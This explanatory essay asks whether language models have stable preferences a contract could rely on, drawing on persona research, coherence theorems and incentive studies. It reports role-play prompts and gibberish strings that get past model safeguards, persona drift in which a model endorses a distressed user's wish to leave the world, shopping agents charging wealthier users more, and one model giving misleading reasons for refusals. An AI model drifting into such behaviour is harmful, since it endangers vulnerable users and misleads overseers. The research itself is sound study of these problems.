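Language models make mistakes that few human characters would make. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see what such a string could suggest about the speaker. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is still simulating the Assistant, only badly, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but the account is difficult to refute if behaviour that fits a character supports it and behaviour that doesn't fit is treated as a faulty performance.

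A deeper objection is that the characters may not account for everything the system pursues. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views and do not choose between them. At one extreme, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. At the other, it resembles a simulation engine with no goals, and every goal belongs to a character. In between, training might add a simple mechanism for selecting characters. For example, a system trained to keep users engaged might learn to select whichever character holds a given user's attention. The system would then pursue attention even if none of the characters wanted it.

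The strongest version of the role-play idea, in which post-training leaves a pure predictor of text, looks too simple. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to decide between them, then stopped the text just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. One task, a question about dice, was among the model's favourites, and the other, a program for poisoning a city's water, was among its least favoured. The model continued with the result that led to the dice question 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Similar prompts produced the same tendency, while the version of the model from before post-training gave each result about half the time. A pure predictor would have treated the coin as fair, but the Assistant's preferences affected the result even though it was part of the user's message.

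The effect still does not show whether the model itself has acquired those preferences or has learned to predict stories in which things go the Assistant's way. Marks and colleagues also expect that much heavier post-training could create goals that belong to no persona, since neural networks can learn to play superhuman chess and Go through trial and error, without human examples. They have not noticed the account becoming a worse guide as post-training increased during 2025, but they describe this as an impression rather than a measurement.

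### The Assistant Axis

If the Assistant is one character among many, researchers should be able to locate it among the others inside a model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for it in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

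Lu and colleagues chose 275 roles, such as reviewer, lawyer, ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, for instance about people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model discarded answers that did not take on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get one point per role. They did the same for the model's default behaviour.

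They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the direction of greatest variation ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and hermits to ones such as evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant lay almost at the consultants' end of this direction, and towards the middle of the other main directions. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the line from the average of the roles to the default Assistant. This axis points almost the same way as the direction of greatest variation.

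They next tested whether the axis affects behaviour by pushing the model along it as it wrote, a technique called steering. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and pushed away from the Assistant, it stopped naming its developer when asked where it came from and said it was born in São Paulo. A push towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a villainous role. The same push made versions of Gemma and a Llama model from before post-training describe themselves more often as therapists and consultants and mention a religious purpose less often. Much of the Assistant seems to come from helpful human characters learned in pretraining. This agrees with the persona selection account, and Marks and colleagues cite it as support, though the two papers share an author, Jack Lindsey.

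To see what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Each pairing of a tested model and a simulated user had 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when the conversation was about coding or writing. They drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional problems as if in therapy or questioned them about the nature of AI, even though the user wasn't trying to break their safeguards.

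| Messages that kept the model near the Assistant | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own workings |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what its experience is like |
| Requests to edit or refine a draft | Requests for writing in a particular authorial voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional vulnerability |

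The user's latest message mattered most. From its content alone, the researchers could predict between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Each message therefore largely set the persona's position afresh rather than shifting it a certain distance from where it had been, which would have made the movement easier to predict. One conversation began with an instruction to play a broker of inside information. Ordinary questions about how to research investments gradually brought Qwen back towards the Assistant, and in half of the reruns it then refused to explain how to get a fake passport. The latest message still depends on the earlier ones, because the user wrote it in response to them. A conversation can therefore move a model steadily away from its default even if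 the model's previous position has little direct effect on its next one.

A character's position on the axis measures how unlike the Assistant it is, but not what it wants. The further a model had moved from the Assistant in its first reply, the more often it answered a harmful question in its second, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues did not measure preferences between outcomes, so their results cannot show how much of a utility function changes when a model drifts.

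They also tried to hold the persona in place with a method they call activation capping, which steps in only when the model has moved too far. At selected layers it replaces the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, and the formula adds three units of v, which returns the position to 5. The best value for τ was the 25th percentile of positions across the answers used to map the roles, which is roughly where a typical Assistant answer lies.

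Lu and colleagues capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On prompts that assigned a role in order to extract harmful answers, the rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%. Scores did not fall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few settings improved them slightly. The researchers chose the best setting by its results on these same tests, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. Before capping, these prompts drew harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction still leaves many harmful answers.

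The researchers also replayed whole conversations with the user's messages unchanged. Without capping, Llama eventually endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it recognised severe distress and suggested contact with other people. Most of the users in these studies were simulated, and the models were mid-sized and had not been trained in extended reasoning. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, so a principal that rents a model over the internet usually can't apply it.

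### Changed preferences or a changed reading of the context?

Two explanations fit all the evidence so far. The first is that the model has different preferences in different contexts because a different character is choosing in each. The second is that the model has one stable aim, to produce what the context calls for, and only its interpretation of the context changes. If the second is right, a model that ranks an AI system's values above a human life in a school essay may do so only because it predicts that the essay needs a striking argument.

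A model's choices alone cannot show whether its preferences change with context or only its estimate of what suits the context. Let u(x, c) be the utility that a model appears to give outcome x in context c. Under the first explanation, u(x, c) is the model's preference in that context, while under the second it is the model's estimate of how well x suits c. Both explanations predict the same choice for every pair of outcomes in every context. Trhlik and colleagues accept that their work does not distinguish shifts in preference from shifts in what the model infers about the user's expectations, and they point out that their finding of context dependence holds either way.

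The difference matters to a principal. In the worked example, suppose the agent works quickly because it thinks the task is informal. A sentence explaining that accuracy matters might then get careful work without a bonus, and the principal would earn 9 instead of 6.75. If the context has instead given the agent a real aversion to careful work, the explanation would not be enough.

The closest existing test is *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), which had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks and fitted utilities to the choices. It then used data from the default Assistant alone to train a probe, a simple formula that estimates a task's utility from the model's activations. On new tasks, the probe's estimates correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When Gemma was prompted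 to act as an evil character, the probe's scores reversed, with harmful tasks above benign ones. The scores of a comparison probe that used another model's representation of the same text did not reverse.

The direction that the probe uses also affects choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. As they varied the strength and sign, the share of choices going to the favoured task went from about 1% to 99%. They considered whether the direction represents obedience to the persona prompt instead of preference, but two results count against this. They could steer the evil character into choosing benign tasks, which goes against its prompt. The probe also tracked Gemma's choices when the prompt set two tastes against each other, such as a love of maths and a dislike of cheese, and the task was a maths problem about cheese. The prompt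 included no instruction about which taste should take priority.

This is good evidence against bare obedience. It is weaker evidence against the second explanation, because a model estimating what a maths-loving, cheese-hating character would choose would also need an internal score for each task, and steering that score would change its choice. Gilg and colleagues say that they have not ruled out every explanation based on following instructions. They also looked for preferences common to all the personas, which one might expect if a single agent were playing them all, and found no clear sign of any. But an aim of doing what the context calls for need not favour any task over another, so this search would not detect it. Steering with the same direction had no comparable effect on Qwen, so the evidence that the direction controls choices comes from one model.

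A more precise experiment would vary the kind of task separately from what the reader wants, since the two usually change together. Researchers could pick two outcomes, A and B, for which a model's choice differs between a news article and a school essay, and then state the reader's wishes in both tasks. In one version the reader hopes for A, in another the reader hopes for B, and in a third the reader is equally happy with either and will never learn which the model chose. A control version would instead add an irrelevant sentence of the same length, in case extra text alone weakens the effect of the task. The researchers would also ask the model what the reader wants, to check that it had understood the statement.

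Suppose the model picks A 70% of the time in the article and 40% of the time in the essay. If only its reading of the reader's wishes differs, the 30-point gap should nearly close once both tasks state the same wishes, because the model has little left to infer. If its preferences differ, much of the gap should remain, especially in the third version, where the reader's wishes favour neither outcome. The researchers could then require some tedious work, such as a long stretch of sorting, before the model gets the outcome it picked. A model that aims only to satisfy an indifferent reader has no reason to do the sorting for A's sake, but one that prefers A in that context might do it.

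A defender of the second explanation could still say that the essay calls for a character who insists on A whatever the reader thinks and whatever the character loses by it. No experiment on choices could refute this, but a principal does not need to refute it. If an agent insists on A even at a loss, the principal has to pay it to give A up, and so must treat that insistence as a preference when writing the contract.

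## Can one utility function describe choices that depend on context?

If the principal has to treat what an agent insists on in one context as a preference, the simplest way to repair the theory is to make utility depend on context, replacing u(x) with U(x, c), the utility of outcome x in context c. A model that ranks x above y in a news article and y above x in a school essay then has one fixed utility function, with U(x, article) > U(y, article) and U(x, essay) < U(y, essay). Its objective is the same in both tasks, and a principal who knows U and can see c can calculate a bonus as before.

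Economists have defended fixed preferences in similar ways. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that tastes are stable over time and similar between people, so economists should trace changes in behaviour to prices and circumstances. On their account, someone listens to more and more classical music because past listening has built up skill, which makes each further hour yield more of the appreciation they always valued. Models of state-dependent utility, which economists use to study insurance, let the value of an outcome vary with the state of the world. For example, an umbrella is worth more in the rain, and money may be worth more or less to someone who is ill.

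Both precedents limit how utility can change, but U(x, c) does not. Stigler and Becker distrusted explanations based on changed tastes because they can account for any behaviour after the fact. The only change they allowed in the music lover was a stock that grows with listening. In the umbrella example, everyone knows in advance that rain will make the umbrella more valuable. For a language model, c is the entire input, and nobody has a rule for how each part of it should change utility, such as how a line about a school essay should affect the value of a human life.

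### Why the repair can be empty

Let f be any rule that assigns a choice f(c) to each context c, and let U(x, c) = 1 if x = f(c) and 0 otherwise.

In every context f(c) is the only outcome with a utility of 1, so an agent that follows f always maximises U.

The proof assumes nothing about f, so it holds whether f is a table of random entries or a careful weighing of consequences. Because a utility function can be constructed this way for any possible behaviour, the fact that one exists doesn't help predict what a system will do.

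Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, used the same construction with histories in place of contexts. His utility function gives 1 to an action if the agent's policy would take it after a given history, and 0 to any other action. With such a function, a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds the example of an "agent" that does nothing. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that expected utility trivially describes any behaviour when utility is assigned to whole histories of actions.

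The trick depends on f giving only one choice per context. Suppose researchers ask a model to choose between every pair of 50 outcomes, 1,225 choices in all, within the school essay. A single function U(x, essay) cannot reproduce those choices if any of them form a cycle. Counting the pair on offer as part of the context would let the function fit the cycle too. Something similar happens in ordinary use, where inputs rarely repeat word for word. If every distinct input is its own context, each context has only one choice, and U(x, c) can fit whatever the model did.

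### Do coherence theorems rescue the fixed function?

Some writers on AI expect a capable agent to have a utility function whatever its designers intended. They argue that an agent whose choices fit no such function will eventually give something up and get nothing in return, and that a capable agent would not let this happen. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the standard example, which economists call a money pump. An agent with circular preferences holds A but prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. It pays a cent for each of three swaps and ends up holding A again, three cents poorer.

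An agent with context-dependent preferences also seems vulnerable to losing money through repeated trades. If it prefers A to B in a news article and B to A in an essay, a trader who controls the context can charge it a cent for each swap, indefinitely. A defender of U(x, c) can reply that A in an article and A in an essay are different outcomes, so the agent got what it preferred every time. But by that reasoning, no series of trades could count as a mistake, so the argument from lost money could not support any conclusion.

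The mathematics behind these arguments is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent's choices between gambles maximise some expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
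- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not reverse a preference between them.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) pointed out that this theorem does not mention losses or exploitation. He checked the other theorems that writers on AI cite and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid strategies that are worse by its own preferences. Some concern only beliefs. The one that comes closest, the complete class theorem, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

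Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding one dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg with the dollar. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A utility function cannot represent this gap, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal, which represents indifference, or unequal, which represents a preference.

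Thornley proposes a policy to protect an agent with preference gaps from money pumps, under which the agent never takes an option strictly worse than one it has turned down. Suppose it holds A and has a gap between A and B, and another between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. Without the policy, it may swap A for B and then B for A−, which leaves it worse off than when it started. The policy makes it refuse the second swap, and refusing doesn't go against its preferences because it did not prefer A− to B. The proof assumes that the agent knows the trades in advance and can reason backwards from the last one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that Petersen (2023) formalised a choice rule with the same effect.

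Shah objected in the comments on Thornley's post. He proved that if an agent names a price for moving between any two worlds, and can't lose money on any round trip, then its preferences have no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it only rules out cycles and doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics but disagreeing about whether earlier writers had made a serious error or had just left an assumption unstated.

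Thornley's policy requires the agent to remember what it turned down. A language model instance cannot follow the policy if its input no longer contains the first offer, and neither can two instances that each handle one of the swaps. The policy therefore protects a single long-running instance much better than it protects a company that runs thousands of short ones. This weakens one reason for tolerating gaps in the preferences of a system of many short instances, but it doesn't show that the system's preferences are complete.

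Shah was arguing against a further step, from having a utility function to being goal-directed, which he left as an intuitive notion. If every behaviour maximises some utility function but not every behaviour is goal-directed, then maximising a utility function does not imply being goal-directed. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called this technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that real agents have particular preferences and beliefs, and that coherence constrains what they do once those are given. Another common reply is that training usually scores systems on results, so it weeds out those that go round in circles, even if circling scores highly on some utility function over histories. These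 replies may all be right, but they add a premise about what the agent cares about or how developers trained it, and Shah claimed only that the theorems do not establish goal-directedness without such a premise.

Contracts need a premise of the same kind. The twitching robot maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else, so no bonus for success will change what it does. Agency theory requires a utility function that depends on results and payments in a way the principal can work out beforehand. *Math for AI safety* describes the utility view of agents with a function on whole trajectories. A trajectory includes everything the agent has read, so without further restrictions such a function is as permissive as U(x, c).

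### What gives the function content again

One way to make a context-dependent utility function testable is to use few contexts. If all school essays count as one context, an AI model makes many choices within it, and U(x, essay) can fail to fit them. Another is to restrict how utility may vary between contexts. Trhlik and colleagues' design, with 50 outcomes and five contexts, shows how much these modelling decisions matter.

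Suppose there are 50 outcomes and five contexts, one outcome has a utility of zero in every context, and the random noise in the model's answers is always the same size. A utility function that ignores context then has 49 free parameters, and a separate function for each context takes 5 × 49 = 245 in total. A third option is that contexts only raise or lower the utility of whole categories, so that an essay, for example, adds the same amount to every outcome about animals. With five categories, one of them the reference, and the neutral question as the baseline context, this adds four parameters for each of the other four contexts, for a total of 49 + 16 = 65.

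| Model of the agent | Free numbers for five contexts | Extra numbers for a sixth context |
|---|---|---|
| One function for all contexts | 49 | 0 |
| One function plus category shifts | 65 | 4 |
| A separate function per context | 245 | 49 |

The model with 245 numbers can be tested within the five contexts, because it has to fit 5 × 1,225 = 6,125 pairs. But the other two models are special cases of it, so it will always fit those pairs at least as well as they do. A good fit is therefore no evidence for it over them. It makes no prediction for a sixth context.

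That suggests a test in which researchers would leave out one context, fit each model to the other four, and predict the 1,225 pairs in the omitted context, repeating this for each context. They could allow each model a small sample from the new context, say 40 answers, and score it on the remaining 1,185. Forty answers are enough to roughly estimate four category shifts but too few to estimate 49 separate levels. To estimate the best achievable score, they would fit a function to half of the new context's answers and see how well it predicts the other half.

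Suppose, using invented figures, that the ceiling is 94%. If the single function reaches 93%, context hardly matters and the principal can ignore it. If it reaches 85% and the function with category shifts reaches 92%, a fixed U(x, c) is useful because the shifts capture a pattern that carries over. If both stay near 85%, context changes preferences in a way that neither model captures, and calling the result a fixed utility function adds nothing to a list of past choices.

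Researchers should report results for close pairs separately, because a single function will get most of the easy pairs right and a minimum bonus depends on the close ones. They would also need far more than five contexts, since holding one of five out for testing would leave only four, which is too few to learn a pattern from.

### Keeping only the comparisons that survive every frame

A principal can also stop looking for a complete utility function and use only the part of the agent's ranking that stays the same across contexts. Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein provided the terms for this in *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008). In their model, a choice problem consists of a set of options and a frame. The frame is an observable feature, such as the order of a list or which option is the default, that has no bearing on the merits of the options but may affect the choice. They then collected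 everything a person would choose from a given set under at least one frame, and asked when those choices match the choices of someone with an ordinary ranking and some ties.

A shopper who buys the first acceptable coat on a list may buy the blue one under one order and the grey one under another. Across all possible orders, she buys every acceptable coat at least once and never an unacceptable one, as if she ranked the acceptable coats equally and above the rest. So a single ranking that ignores order can describe the full set of her choices, even though each choice depends on the order. For some other patterns of context-dependent choice, no such ranking exists.

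B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel built a ranking for choices that depend on context in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). Under their rule, x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, however the choice is framed. If the person chooses x over y in one frame and y over x in another, the rule doesn't rank them.

For example, an agent can deliver a thorough report late, a rough report on time, or nothing. Its utilities for these outcomes, measured in units of payment, depend on whether the request is framed as a formal brief or a casual message.

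| Outcome | Utility, formal brief | Utility, casual message |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough report, late | 3 | 1 |
| Rough report, on time | 2 | 2.5 |
| No report | 0 | 0 |

The agent prefers either report to none in both frames, so the ranking keeps those two comparisons. It omits the comparison between the reports, because the agent prefers the thorough one in the formal brief and the rough one in the casual message. The ranking is therefore incomplete, with the kind of gap that Thornley describes. Adding a payment of 1 to the thorough report does not close the gap, because the utilities of the thorough and rough reports become 4 and 2 in the formal brief, but 2 and 2.5 in the casual message. With a payment of 2, they become 5 and 2, and 3 and 2.5, respectively, so the thorough report ranks first in both frames.

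The ranking's claims are modest and justified. Its weakness is that each new frame can only remove comparisons. If a prompt told the agent to be as unhelpful as possible, the agent might rank "no report" first, which would remove every comparison in the example. Bernheim and Rangel allowed for discarding choices made when the person evidently misunderstood the options. A more practical filter for a principal is to include only the frames that its agent will encounter in use.

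They devised the ranking to judge what makes people better off when their choices conflict, whereas a principal wants to forecast what its agent will do. The missing comparisons make the ranking less useful for forecasting. A principal may well know that today's request is a formal brief, and it can then predict more from the full ranking for that frame than from the part common to both frames.

### Measuring the map from inputs to actions

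Even if any behaviour can count as utility maximisation, we can still ask when that description is better than a plain table of inputs and outputs. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) give a way to calculate this in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which optimises a function. Each description assigns a probability to each step of the observed behaviour. Starting from even odds, they then use Bayes' rule to calculate the odds between the two descriptions.

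In the test, the experimenters moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device description has to learn an action for each of 24 situations, which combine six kinds of cell in front of the triangle with four possible last moves. Under the agent description, the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons and takes a best move most of the time. The table gives each description's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the whole path, so lower is better.

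| Path of the triangle | Loss as a device | Loss as an agent with one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

An agent with one fixed goal describes the fourth path worse than a device with no goal does. But Orseau and colleagues also tried an agent that may change its goal along the way, with a probability of switching that falls over time. Its loss was 30.3, which is 34.2 lower than the device's, so it made the path several hundred trillion times as probable as the device did. A system whose goal changes can therefore still be an agent in a useful sense, as long as it changes goals rarely enough for each goal to explain a long stretch of behaviour.

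The odds depend on the descriptions the observer starts with, and here the observer knew that there were only four possible goals. Nobody has a short list of possible goals for a language model. The method still shows that being only a mapping from text to text doesn't rule out a model being an agent. For example, the network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is purely reactive, yet the shortest useful description of it is that it wants to win.

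In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) treat language models that shop on a user's behalf as devices, making "no assumptions that the agent has intentions or even a utility function." They measured how the prices of recommended options change with what the agent can find out about the user. Thirteen models each chose five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes, for 32 invented users who differed in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The request did not mention income. The main measure is the average price recommended to wealthy users minus the average for users in financial trouble.

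Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain with usable data. When Claude Opus 4.8 had access to the user's profile, the price gap between its recommendations to wealthier and less wealthy users was 198 dollars on flights and 284 dollars a month on insurance. Blocking the financial entries in the profile nearly closed the gap in the capable models, while blocking other attributes mostly left it in place. When the agents had only the user's emails, they inferred wealth from those. Claude Opus 4.8's gap on flights was 248 dollars after it read two emails and 59 dollars after it read the whole inbox, perhaps because it opened the financial emails first and the rest weakened their effect.

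An economist could describe most of this with a utility function that makes testable predictions. The agent would value quality minus λ times price, where λ is smaller for wealthier users because a dollar matters less to them. This adds one number per type of user, and a λ estimated on flights could be tested on insurance. It would also make the behaviour look reasonable, since wealthy travellers may well want the better seat. Priyanshu and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether recommending the more expensive options leaves users worse off.

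The function fails when the user asks for the cheapest flight, because the user's wealth should then make no difference. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap between the average prices recommended to wealthy and poor users shrank to about 20 dollars. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging 336 dollars to wealthy users and 128 dollars to poor ones. Stating a numerical limit worked better than asking for the "cheapest" flight and brought the gap close to zero for most capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A function that covered all these cases would have to depend on the wording of the request as well as the user's wealth. The measured map only records this dependence, and only for invented users, mock price lists and single requests.

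The map is limited to the inputs someone has varied. These experiments offered the agents no payment, so they cannot show how a payment would affect the agents' choices. A utility function that includes payments, by contrast, predicts the effect of a bonus nobody has tried. A principal who prefers the map can add the bonus to the list of inputs and measure the response. In the worked example, let q be the share of tasks on which the agent works carefully when the bonus is 2.5. The principal then earns (0.5 + 0.4q) × 7.5 on average, compared with 5 from quick work and no bonus. The principal gains from the bonus if q is above about 42%, and can check this without knowing the agent's cost of careful work or whether it has a utility function.

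## Does a language model respond to the incentives in a contract?

A contract works only if the promised consequence changes what the agent does. Stable preferences don't guarantee this, because a model might rank outcomes in the same order in every context and still do the same work whichever outcome the principal promised.

A bonus that works can still cost more than it brings in. In the worked example, suppose the agent already works carefully on a share s of its tasks without a bonus, so that the principal earns 10 × (0.5 + 0.4s) on average. With the bonus of 2.5, the principal earns at most 6.75 on average, and only if the agent works carefully every time. The bonus can therefore raise the principal's earnings only if s is below about 44%. If the agent already works carefully on half its tasks, for example, the principal earns 7 without the bonus and would earn less with it, even if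 the agent then worked carefully on every task.

### Offering a model the outcomes it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether models work better for outcomes with high utility, as estimated from each model's own choices between pairs of outcomes. They used the seven models whose fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. For example, GPT-5.4 mini ranked saving 60 humans near the top of the species list and saving one king cobra near the bottom.

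The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote two entries on the same task. The prompts differed only in the outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking for one entry and from the bottom third for the other.

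Three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini) judged each pair by majority vote, without seeing the promised outcomes. They saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided pairs (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain.

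This would mean little if the judges could not detect better work or if the models were already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman therefore changed other parts of the prompt and judged the entries the same way. The table gives the share of decided pairs won by the first version named in each row.

| Versions compared | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
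| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

In the second row, both versions promised the same funding for a children's hospital, but one added an appeal about how much the competition mattered. The appeal improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so a plain request was evidently enough to make the models do better than they normally did. In the last row, the researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and removed outright refusals before comparing the entries. The remaining entries were worse than those produced for no stated cause.

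Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the preferred outcomes were not attractive enough. If so, the preferred side should have won more often as the gap in utility widened. They found no reliable trend, although the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps had the highest win rate, at 57.3%. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not help either.

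### How far the null result reaches

The confidence interval is consistent with a small effect, but it probably overstates the size of any such effect because the researchers left out the 4,535 of 8,400 pairs on which the judges tied. Counting a tie as half a win for each side cuts the preferred outcome's advantage to about half a percentage point.

The language models used as judges favoured longer texts. The instruction to try hard made essays about 17 words longer and failure reports about 66 words longer, so some of its apparent effect on quality may be due to length. But after the researchers adjusted for length, a separate model asked to compare specific qualities still found deeper arguments in the essays and more concrete recommendations in the reports. The promised outcome changed length by less than two words in both tasks. The null result does not depend entirely on the judges,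 because the promised outcome also made little difference on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. Models solved 57.7% of problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a dispreferred one and 57.3% with no incentive.

A harder problem is that the sponsor did not exist. A model that cared about the outcome but disbelieved the prompt would have no reason to work harder, so it would give the same null result as a model that did not care. The harmful causes were also fictional, yet they lowered quality, which counts against disbelief as the whole explanation. Disbelief could still be the whole explanation, because training may make a model react to any mention of a harmful cause, whether or not it believes the cause will get the money.

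A better test would use a promise that the researchers can keep and the model can check. Wang and colleagues found that models avoid long, tedious tasks when they can choose. Researchers could promise a model that good work on one task will spare it a tedious one later in the same conversation, and keep the promise over several rounds. They could compare its work with that of a model that gets the same relief however well it works. If only the first model's work improved, being told about the relief could not by itself explain the improvement.

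Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured by the standard method do not act as incentives. The evidence is good for outcomes of this kind, which are promised in a sentence of the prompt. They concede that they did not test the strongest current models, because of the cost, and that preference-seeking might appear in settings they did not try.

### Accepting a task and doing it well

Elicited preferences do predict some behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how five unnamed frontier models ranked 72 entities that a person might donate to. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two entities to support. The correlations between the models' advice and their own rankings were between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among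 36 of the entities, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

Part of this agreement is unsurprising, since asking which entity deserves a donation is close to asking which one the model prefers. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own opinions. All five models refused to give donation advice more often when the entities ranked low. These refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing.

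The link between a model's preferences and its performance weakened when the task had a right answer. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes/no questions about short passages and said that correct answers would win the user money to donate to a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, one showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no relationship. The effects were tiny. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or roughly 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

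The researchers also tried longer tasks, including cybersecurity puzzles, that required tools such as web search and a programming environment. They found no effect of preference, but with only ten entities per model, this part of the study could have missed a small one. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so they measured something closer to a reflex than a considered decision to work harder.

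In Holmström's model, a contract has to give the agent reason to accept the task and then to choose the careful action. Slama and colleagues' results suggest that preferences affect whether a model accepts a task more than how much effort it makes, although the models differed. On the reading questions, one model refused more often when the money would go to entities it ranked low, another refused more often when it would go to entities it ranked high, and two never refused. A model's stated reason for refusing may also be misleading. When the beneficiary was an entity it ranked low, one model was more likely to object that answering would be cheating.

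A bonus normally goes to the agent itself, and preferences about an agent's own gains also seem to carry over badly from one context to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how language models answer direct questions about payoffs with how they play games. The researchers fitted preferences to the answers and used them to predict play in the last round of each game, when there are no later moves to plan for. They looked at the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality between the two, and the effect on the environment. The predictions were most consistently wrong for the model's own monetary payoff.

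### Tips, threats and computing budgets

Users have tried the simpler incentives of promising the model a tip or threatening it. Zhou and Ackerman cite some earlier studies which found that emotional appeals, and telling the model that a task is important, can improve answers. In a 2025 report from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues tested tips and threats on difficult multiple-choice questions. Neither generally had a significant effect on accuracy. The same wording could raise or lower a model's score on an individual question, but there was no way to know in advance which.

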